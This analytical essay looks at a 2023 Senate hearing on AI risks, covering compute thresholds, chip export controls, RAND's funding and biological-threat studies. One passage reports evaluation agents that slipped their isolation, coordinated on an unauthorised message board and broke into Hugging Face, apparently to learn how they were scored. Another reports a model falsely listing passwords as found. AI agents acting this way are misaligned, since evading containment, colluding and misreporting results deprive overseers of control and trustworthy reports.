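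A training threshold does not count the computing that people do with a finished model, and it does not cover people who steal a model or download a free one. Matheny told the senators to be cautious about releasing language models openly. The threshold is also of little use for small, specialised models, which is why the order set a limit a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. About 32 H100s could reach that lower limit in 90 days.

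### Objections to compute controls

Better methods also reduce the compute developers need. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, and developers could train it with about 4,000 of the H100s in the example.

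In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model trained with far less computation than the reporting threshold could compete with leading American ones. The model uses 37 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per piece, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Sinofsky (2023), in *206. On Congressional Hearings On Artificial Intelligence (May 2023)*, had already called regulation by compute or model size short-sighted, comparing it to rules on databases written when a disk drive held 30 megabytes.

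This is a strong argument against a fixed threshold, but a weaker one against compute controls in general. Whoever has the most chips can use the same improvements, so the biggest training runs still tend to produce the most capable models. Officials can reasonably use a threshold to choose which models to examine first, if they revise it often, but it is a poor way to decide that a model is safe.

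The strength of the privacy objection depends on what the government tracks. A record that certain chips are in a Texas data centre reveals little about anyone. Matheny also suggested tracking what people use the hardware for, which could expose companies' research or their customers' data. Controls that let someone slow a chip remotely also create a security risk, because a hacker might take them over. Nvidia made this argument against "kill switches" in August 2025. But location checks do not require a kill switch, and in December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country its chips were in.

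The most basic objection was that Matheny had offered warnings where the other witnesses offered documented cases. His written testimony cites sources for America's lead in AI, China's strategy and military uses of AI, but none for the cyber, disinformation or biological threats. The usual reply is that a government cannot wait for an engineered pandemic before preparing for one. If a pandemic that would kill ten million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the average toll is 10,000 deaths a year. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on the probability, and nobody at the hearing had an estimate. Experiments are therefore important because they can at least test parts of the threat.

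### RAND's funding and the 2023 order

Venkatasubramanian later criticised the money behind such warnings. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given RAND $5.5 million in April for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny could spend both grants as he chose. Moskovitz had also invested in the AI company Anthropic, and in September Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee the company. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that the focus on cataclysmic risk was "speculative science fiction" and that he feared it would use up Congress's limited attention.

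RAND replied that it had strict rules against funders influencing its conclusions, and that Matheny had no financial interest as a trustee. Matheny testified in March, before either grant, so the grants cannot have paid for that testimony. But the foundation had already provided nearly all the funding for the Georgetown centre he founded. Open Philanthropy also lists a $10.5 million gift to RAND after the April grant, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025) records another $2.5 million in May 2025, both again for Matheny to allocate.

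RAND also helped with Biden's order. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected in a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (2024). He cited a second Politico report, which said that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section containing the reporting rules. Cruz argued that the order would protect established AI companies and help the government restrict speech. According to his letter, a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order.

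These accounts can all be true, since an organisation can contribute drafts without its president writing them. The order's 10^26 threshold and its use of the Defense Production Act match what Matheny had told Congress, which suggests influence but does not prove that RAND supplied the number. In his spoken testimony in March, Matheny had asked for "appropriate checks on conflicts of interest" when outside experts advise the government. Publishing RAND's drafts and its funders' names alongside the order would have been one such check.

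The funding might explain why the security case received so much attention, but it is not evidence for or against the case. RAND's first major experiment on the subject did not support the alarm.

### Tests of the biological threat

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked researchers to play terrorists or other non-state attackers. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. Eight experts in biology or security scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. Mouton, Lucas and Guest combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven plans. Scores of 8 and 2, for example, give 4 (the square root of 8 × 2) instead of the ordinary average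 of 5.

RAND found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model. This was reassuring about the models of summer 2023, but only four teams worked without one, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Walsh (2024) pointed to a team of language-model experts that RAND added partway through, which scored almost twice as high as the ordinary teams on the same scenario. RAND concluded that a team's makeup seemed to matter more than access to a model. But no equally skilled team worked without a model, so the experiment can't show how much of the high score came from the team's skill and how much from the model. None of the teams produced a plan that the expert judges thought likely to succeed.

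On 31 December 2025, RAND published a much more worrying assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey held extended dialogues with three 2024 models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They reported that the models gave accurate guidance on a laboratory task relevant to producing viruses, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They disputed the common view that such work depends on hands-on skill that people can't put into words.

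The two studies measured different things, so the later result does not simply reverse the earlier one. The 2024 experiment compared people with and without a model, while Brent and McKelvey judged whether the models' instructions were right. The danger they describe requires accurate instructions, but a beginner might still fail to carry them out, or might have found them elsewhere. A controlled laboratory trial with beginners, using a harmless substitute, would be better evidence than either study.

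A third RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to the concern about AI and biological design that Matheny raised with Peters. It tested whether seven AI agents, which can operate other software, could choose and run specialised biology programs. The agents managed the first steps, which could reduce the expertise an attacker needs. The researchers called for further tests of whether agents can use the programs to design anything.

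### AI in real cyberattacks

The evidence for the cyber threat is stronger now that it includes real attacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as listing passwords as found when they did not work.

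The attack partly confirms what Matheny told Hassan. AI did most of the work in a serious hacking campaign, but for a state that already had hackers rather than for a newcomer. The attack also shows a limit of chip controls. The attackers used an American company's commercial service and did not have to steal a model or import a chip, so only the company's checks on its customers could have stopped them.

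By 2026, governments were treating AI hacking as an urgent problem, and AI agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes how Anthropic and the Trump administration first tried to restrict access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities. Experts soon realised that other companies, including Chinese ones, had similar abilities or soon would. On 2 June Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse for government and industry to find and repair software flaws together. The Brennan Center notes that the order gives the government at most 30 days to test models before general release, after Trump rejected a draft that allowed 90.

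### Chip rules since 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending its reporting requirement. The repeal also affected the civil-rights case because the order had guided agencies on AI's risks to people's rights, as the Center for American Progress' *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order* pointed out.

The Trump administration kept export controls on chips but changed its mind about how strict they should be. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it reversed that decision. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

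The government later closed a gap in its rules that had let Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the wait between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such chips overseas. If so, compute controls can slow a capable rival even when better methods reduce the computing power it needs.

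Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, PBS News reported. His testimony strengthens the case for location checks, because an export licence cannot show where a chip goes after a dishonest buyer receives it. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a bill in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, that would require these checks on export-controlled chips. The bill would mandate part of what Matheny had asked the government to "consider", though it covers where chips are and not what people compute on them. Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill on the day Huang testified, according to The Washington Sun.

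## How the two cases were weighed

In his last question, Peters asked all three witnesses what risks AGI posed, how likely it was in the near future, and how soon Congress might have to face the harder problems it would bring. The witnesses had mostly answered questions about their own subjects until then, so this was the closest the hearing came to a debate between the two cases.

Givens left the likelihood to her "more technical colleagues" and said she never wanted to make a prediction on a congressional panel. She expected advanced systems to raise many of the existing problems, "but simply supercharged". Agencies could not yet respond properly to the ways AI was already harming people, and she thought they had to get these fundamentals right before they could take on the next generation of problems.

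Peters was not entirely satisfied. He said governments had usually enjoyed the promise of a new technology, waited for the harm and then regulated. He feared AI was moving too fast for that, and wanted Congress to think "a few steps ahead".

Venkatasubramanian answered that "AGI does not keep me up at night". He worried about people going to jail because of an error in a machine-learning system, and said the problem would be the same if a more advanced system made the error. Matheny said he did not know how near AGI was. He thought some steps would help in either case, including independent tests and audits, more expertise in government, and knowing where large amounts of computing power were going.

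In his prepared statement, Venkatasubramanian denied that AI was "about to bring about the downfall of humanity". He left this out when he spoke, but he also cut much else to fit the time, so the omission is not evidence that he had changed his mind.

### Whether new harms are old harms "supercharged"

Venkatasubramanian's answer contains an argument in three steps:

1. More powerful AI will cause the same kinds of harm as existing AI.
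2. Rules written for existing harms will therefore adapt as the technology improves.
3. Congress should therefore concentrate on existing harms.

The argument works well for his own example. If a court jails someone because of a faulty risk score, that person needs an explanation and a human who can correct the mistake, whether the score came from a spreadsheet or from AGI.

Appeals and tests for errors and bias work badly against a pathogen that someone designs with AI. No one has made a decision about the victims that they could appeal. The AI may also be working correctly, since the attacker needs accurate answers, so a test for errors and bias would miss the danger.

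A recent incident falls somewhere between these examples. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

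Venkatasubramanian's demand for clear lines of responsibility applies here, because OpenAI was running the agents. But most of the safeguards he proposed protect people from a system that someone has chosen to use on them, and nobody had chosen to use these agents on Hugging Face. A rule requiring companies to test systems before release would not have prevented the break-in, which happened during a test, though rules on how to contain and monitor systems during testing might have. Matheny came nearest to proposing such rules when he asked for measures to stop AI systems "from misbehaving due to accidents or adversaries", but he was discussing only systems that the government buys or develops.

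Givens's version of the argument is stronger because it does not require future harms to resemble present ones. Her point was that an agency that cannot check a benefits formula is unlikely to do well at checking a far more complicated model. That is a good reason to start with the fundamentals, but not to finish them before preparing for other threats.

The witnesses' proposals can also be compared by applying them to MiDAS, Michigan's faulty fraud-detection system, and to the pathogen:

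| Remedy | Who proposed it | MiDAS | Pathogen designed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and outside audits | All three | Could have revealed the false accusations | Could show whether a model gives dangerous help |
| Conditions on government purchases | All three | Could have required a trial before the state relied on the system | Affects only companies that want to sell to the government |
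| Notice and a human appeal | Givens and Venkatasubramanian | Lets an accused person correct the error | No use |
| Chip tracking | Matheny | No use | Might reveal a large, secret project, but not the use of an existing model |
| Spending on biodefence | Matheny | No use | Helps wherever the pathogen came from |

Testing, audits and purchasing conditions could help in both cases, though the tests would differ. A tester would count how many honest claims MiDAS flagged as fraudulent, whereas testing for a biological threat would involve trying to get harmful instructions out of the model. One government office could organise both kinds of test, but it would need different experts for each.

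### The conflict over open models

The two cases conflicted on one subject, the open-sourcing of large language models. Richard Blumenthal was promoting the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would require online platforms to be more transparent and give families more control. When he invited comments, Matheny said the potential for misuse was a reason to be "especially cautious about open sourcing large language models". Blumenthal replied that his bill aimed to increase transparency and that open-sourcing was one way to provide it. His time then ran out, and nobody returned to the subject.

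Blumenthal and Matheny were partly talking about different things. Blumenthal wanted to know how platforms choose what to show children, and a platform can disclose that to regulators or researchers without releasing a language model. Matheny was worried about models that anyone can download. The developer cannot recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards.

The two cases still conflict, because outside researchers can examine an open model for bias without asking the company's permission. In October 2023, Venkatasubramanian (2023) told senators in *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation* that experience with secure systems showed the best way to make them safe was to let everyone stress-test them. His example was a public exercise at the hacking conference DEF CON, where people had tried to make language models misbehave.

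That example supports open testing more than open release. The participants used models through an interface that the organisers provided, so they did not need their own copies. The comparison with ordinary software is also weak, because users of an open-source program have good reason to install the repair when someone finds a flaw, while someone who wants a model's help with an attack has good reason to keep the old version.

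### What the senators asked about

The transcript from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee allows a rough count of the senators' interests. Counting follow-ups, and counting a question once for each witness who was asked to answer it, the six senators put 36 questions to the panel:

| Subject | Givens | Venkatasubramanian | Matheny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, intelligence and China | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
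| Errors, bias and privacy | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Government's own use of AI | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Jobs, skills and diversity | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Children online | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AGI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Disinformation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Copyright | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **14** | **14** | **36** |

Some questions could go in more than one row, but moving a few would not change the overall pattern. The senators spent about equal time on the two cases and much of the remaining time on other matters. Peters asked 16 of the 36 questions.

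The senators asked little about the most distinctive evidence and proposals. None of them mentioned MiDAS, although Peters represents Michigan, and none asked about chip tracking, Matheny's boldest proposal. Peters came closest when he noted that Matheny had written in support of export bans against China and asked why bans might be appropriate. Matheny described the dangers of AI in the Chinese government's hands, including new pathogens and surveillance in Xinjiang, but did not explain the case for bans.

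In closing, Peters mentioned both unfair hiring systems and new biological threats. He said that the United States could lead in AI research and production and also in responsible design, because these were "not mutually exclusive". This answered people who think safeguards will make America lose its lead, but it did not settle how a committee should divide its limited time between civil rights and security.

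### What the committee did next

The full committee's later hearings that year focused more on civil rights. In May 2023, Peters opened a hearing on AI in government by describing an Internal Revenue Service algorithm that was wrongly more likely to recommend Black taxpayers for audit. He also described state algorithms that had caused thousands of people to lose disability benefits.

The September hearing was about how the government buys AI. Peters said in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2023) that agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors, so the government's purchasing conditions could influence the whole industry. Rand Paul repeated his complaint from May about government surveillance and censorship in his opening statement. There was also a hearing on catastrophic risk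 that month, but it was held by a subcommittee.

In November the committee turned to philosophy and history, and Peters warned about surveillance, facial recognition and due process. The economist Daron Acemoglu told the senators that the emphasis on general intelligence "distracts" from more useful technology, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. He wanted tools that help workers, such as one that gives an electrician information to diagnose a rare fault.

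Peters's bills followed the same pattern. The Transparent Automated Governance (TAG) Act of June 2023 had two Republican co-sponsors. It would have required federal agencies to tell people when certain automated systems helped make an important decision about them, and to offer an appeal with human review. Givens and Venkatasubramanian had requested similar safeguards. *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report on the bill, says the harms "are not hypothetical". But the bill covered only federal agencies, so it would not have helped the people Michigan accused.

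The AI LEAD Act, which Peters introduced in July 2023, would have given every agency a chief AI officer. The PREPARED for AI Act of June 2024 was much broader. It would have required agencies to test and monitor high-risk AI (uses that could affect people's rights or safety) and to put protections for civil rights, privacy and security into their contracts. Givens endorsed it in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Committee Passes Peters and Tillis Bipartisan Bill to Ensure the Federal Government*.

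Two of the bill's bans covered practices discussed at the March hearing. The bill would have barred agencies from using AI to read emotions from faces or to create a social scoring system. Venkatasubramanian had called the claims made for emotion reading bogus, and Jordan Peterson had feared social scoring.

The votes on these bills show some of the Republican opinion that was missing in March. The committee approved the TAG Act by 10 votes to 1, with only Paul opposed. Including members who recorded a position in their absence, six of the seven Republicans supported it. All seven opposed the PREPARED for AI Act, which passed by 8 votes to 3, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment (PREPARED)* (2024). The votes do not show the members' reasons, but they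 show that almost all the committee's Republicans could accept notice and appeals when the government made the decisions.

None of the three bills became law. Congress Docket's *TAG Act* (2023) lists no action after August 2023. The Lobby News' *AI LEAD Act* (2023) shows that bill on the Senate calendar from September 2024, and Congress Docket (2024) shows the PREPARED for AI Act there from December. All three expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The idea behind the AI LEAD Act reappears in a bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), which has a subtitle with the act's full name.

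Peters had more success with catastrophic risk before the hearing than with civil rights after it. In 2022 he and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, sponsored the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law that December as part of a larger defence act. *Title 6* of the U.S. Code covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" and includes emerging technologies among the threats. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) mentions AI abuse as a potential new risk of this kind. Peters therefore already knew about the idea when he left it out of his opening statement in March 2023.

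The Act required the government to assess catastrophic risk within a year and again every ten years. RAND, Matheny's organisation, prepared the first assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. RAND (2024) considered the risks from AI alongside those from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes over the next 30 years. The Act made the government study and plan for catastrophe but placed no limits on AI developers.

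### Rights and safety in the budget office's rules

The White House instead imposed much of what Peters's bills would have required. In March 2024 OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum binding on federal agencies. It separated "rights-impacting" AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets benefits, from "safety-impacting" AI, such as one that controls a dam or a power grid. Agencies had to assess, test and monitor both kinds, and generally had to stop using any system that did not comply by December 2024. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, provide human review, and let people opt out where practicable.

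The memorandum's pairing of rights and safety covers little of Matheny's security case, though it resembles a compromise between that case and the civil-rights one. "Safety" meant that the government's own systems should not hurt anyone. A memorandum to agencies cannot stop an outsider from using a commercial model to plan an attack, and this one did not apply to national security systems.

The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum combined the two categories into "high-impact" AI and gave agencies a year to comply. It kept the requirements for testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and appeals, but dropped the specific duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination and the right to opt out.

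Most of the safeguards survived the change of president, including the appeals that would have mattered most to people in the position of Michigan's claimants, but the protection against unequal results was dropped. That December, OMB added rules about a different kind of bias, telling agencies to require in their contracts that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral.

The Congressional Budget Office had expected the administration's orders and memoranda to satisfy most of the TAG Act's requirements. This kept the bill's cost under $500,000 and perhaps made the bill seem less urgent. But a new administration can replace a memorandum whenever it likes, without the act of Congress needed to repeal a law.

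### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Janet Haven ran Data & Society, the institute whose statement had gone into the March record. Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, told a Senate forum on doomsday scenarios that such scenarios "should not distract Congress" from harms Americans were already suffering. She accepted that they deserved some consideration, but she called hypothetical threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable" and thought rules on testing, reporting and human oversight would also help catch new dangers.

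Her own evidence weakens part of this. She praised researchers for testing whether AI could help create poisons and biological weapons. Her example shows that people can investigate at least some catastrophic threats before they happen. It also supports her claim that a general requirement to test AI would help with both kinds of harm, though such a requirement would do so only if testers looked for dangerous abilities as well as unfair results.

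Jan Brauner and Alan Chan had helped to organise a public statement in May 2023, signed by more than 100 AI professors, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) had already replied to the charge of distraction by arguing that present and future harms have common causes: developers do not know how to make AI reliably do what they intend, and competition rewards them for releasing it too soon. They proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and research on social effects.

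The first of these causes fits the Hugging Face break-in and many biased systems, but not the pathogen case, where the AI does what its user intends. Even if the harms share a cause, there may not be enough attention for all of them, which was Venkatasubramanian's worry.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on public opinion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

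This is good evidence that people's worry about one risk does not simply replace their worry about the other. It is weaker evidence about Congress, because a committee that spends a morning on biological weapons cannot use that time to discuss benefits software. Headlines are also a much weaker influence than years of lobbying.

The record of Peters's committee is more relevant, and it shows little sign of distraction. After Matheny's warnings, most of the full committee's AI hearings and bills dealt with how the government used the technology. One committee does not represent all of Congress, and this one was likely to favour the subject because it oversees federal agencies. But the later setbacks for the civil-rights case do not fit the distraction theory well either. The Trump administration cut back disparate-impact enforcement because it objected to that kind of liability, and it had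 already revoked the order that made companies report their largest training runs.
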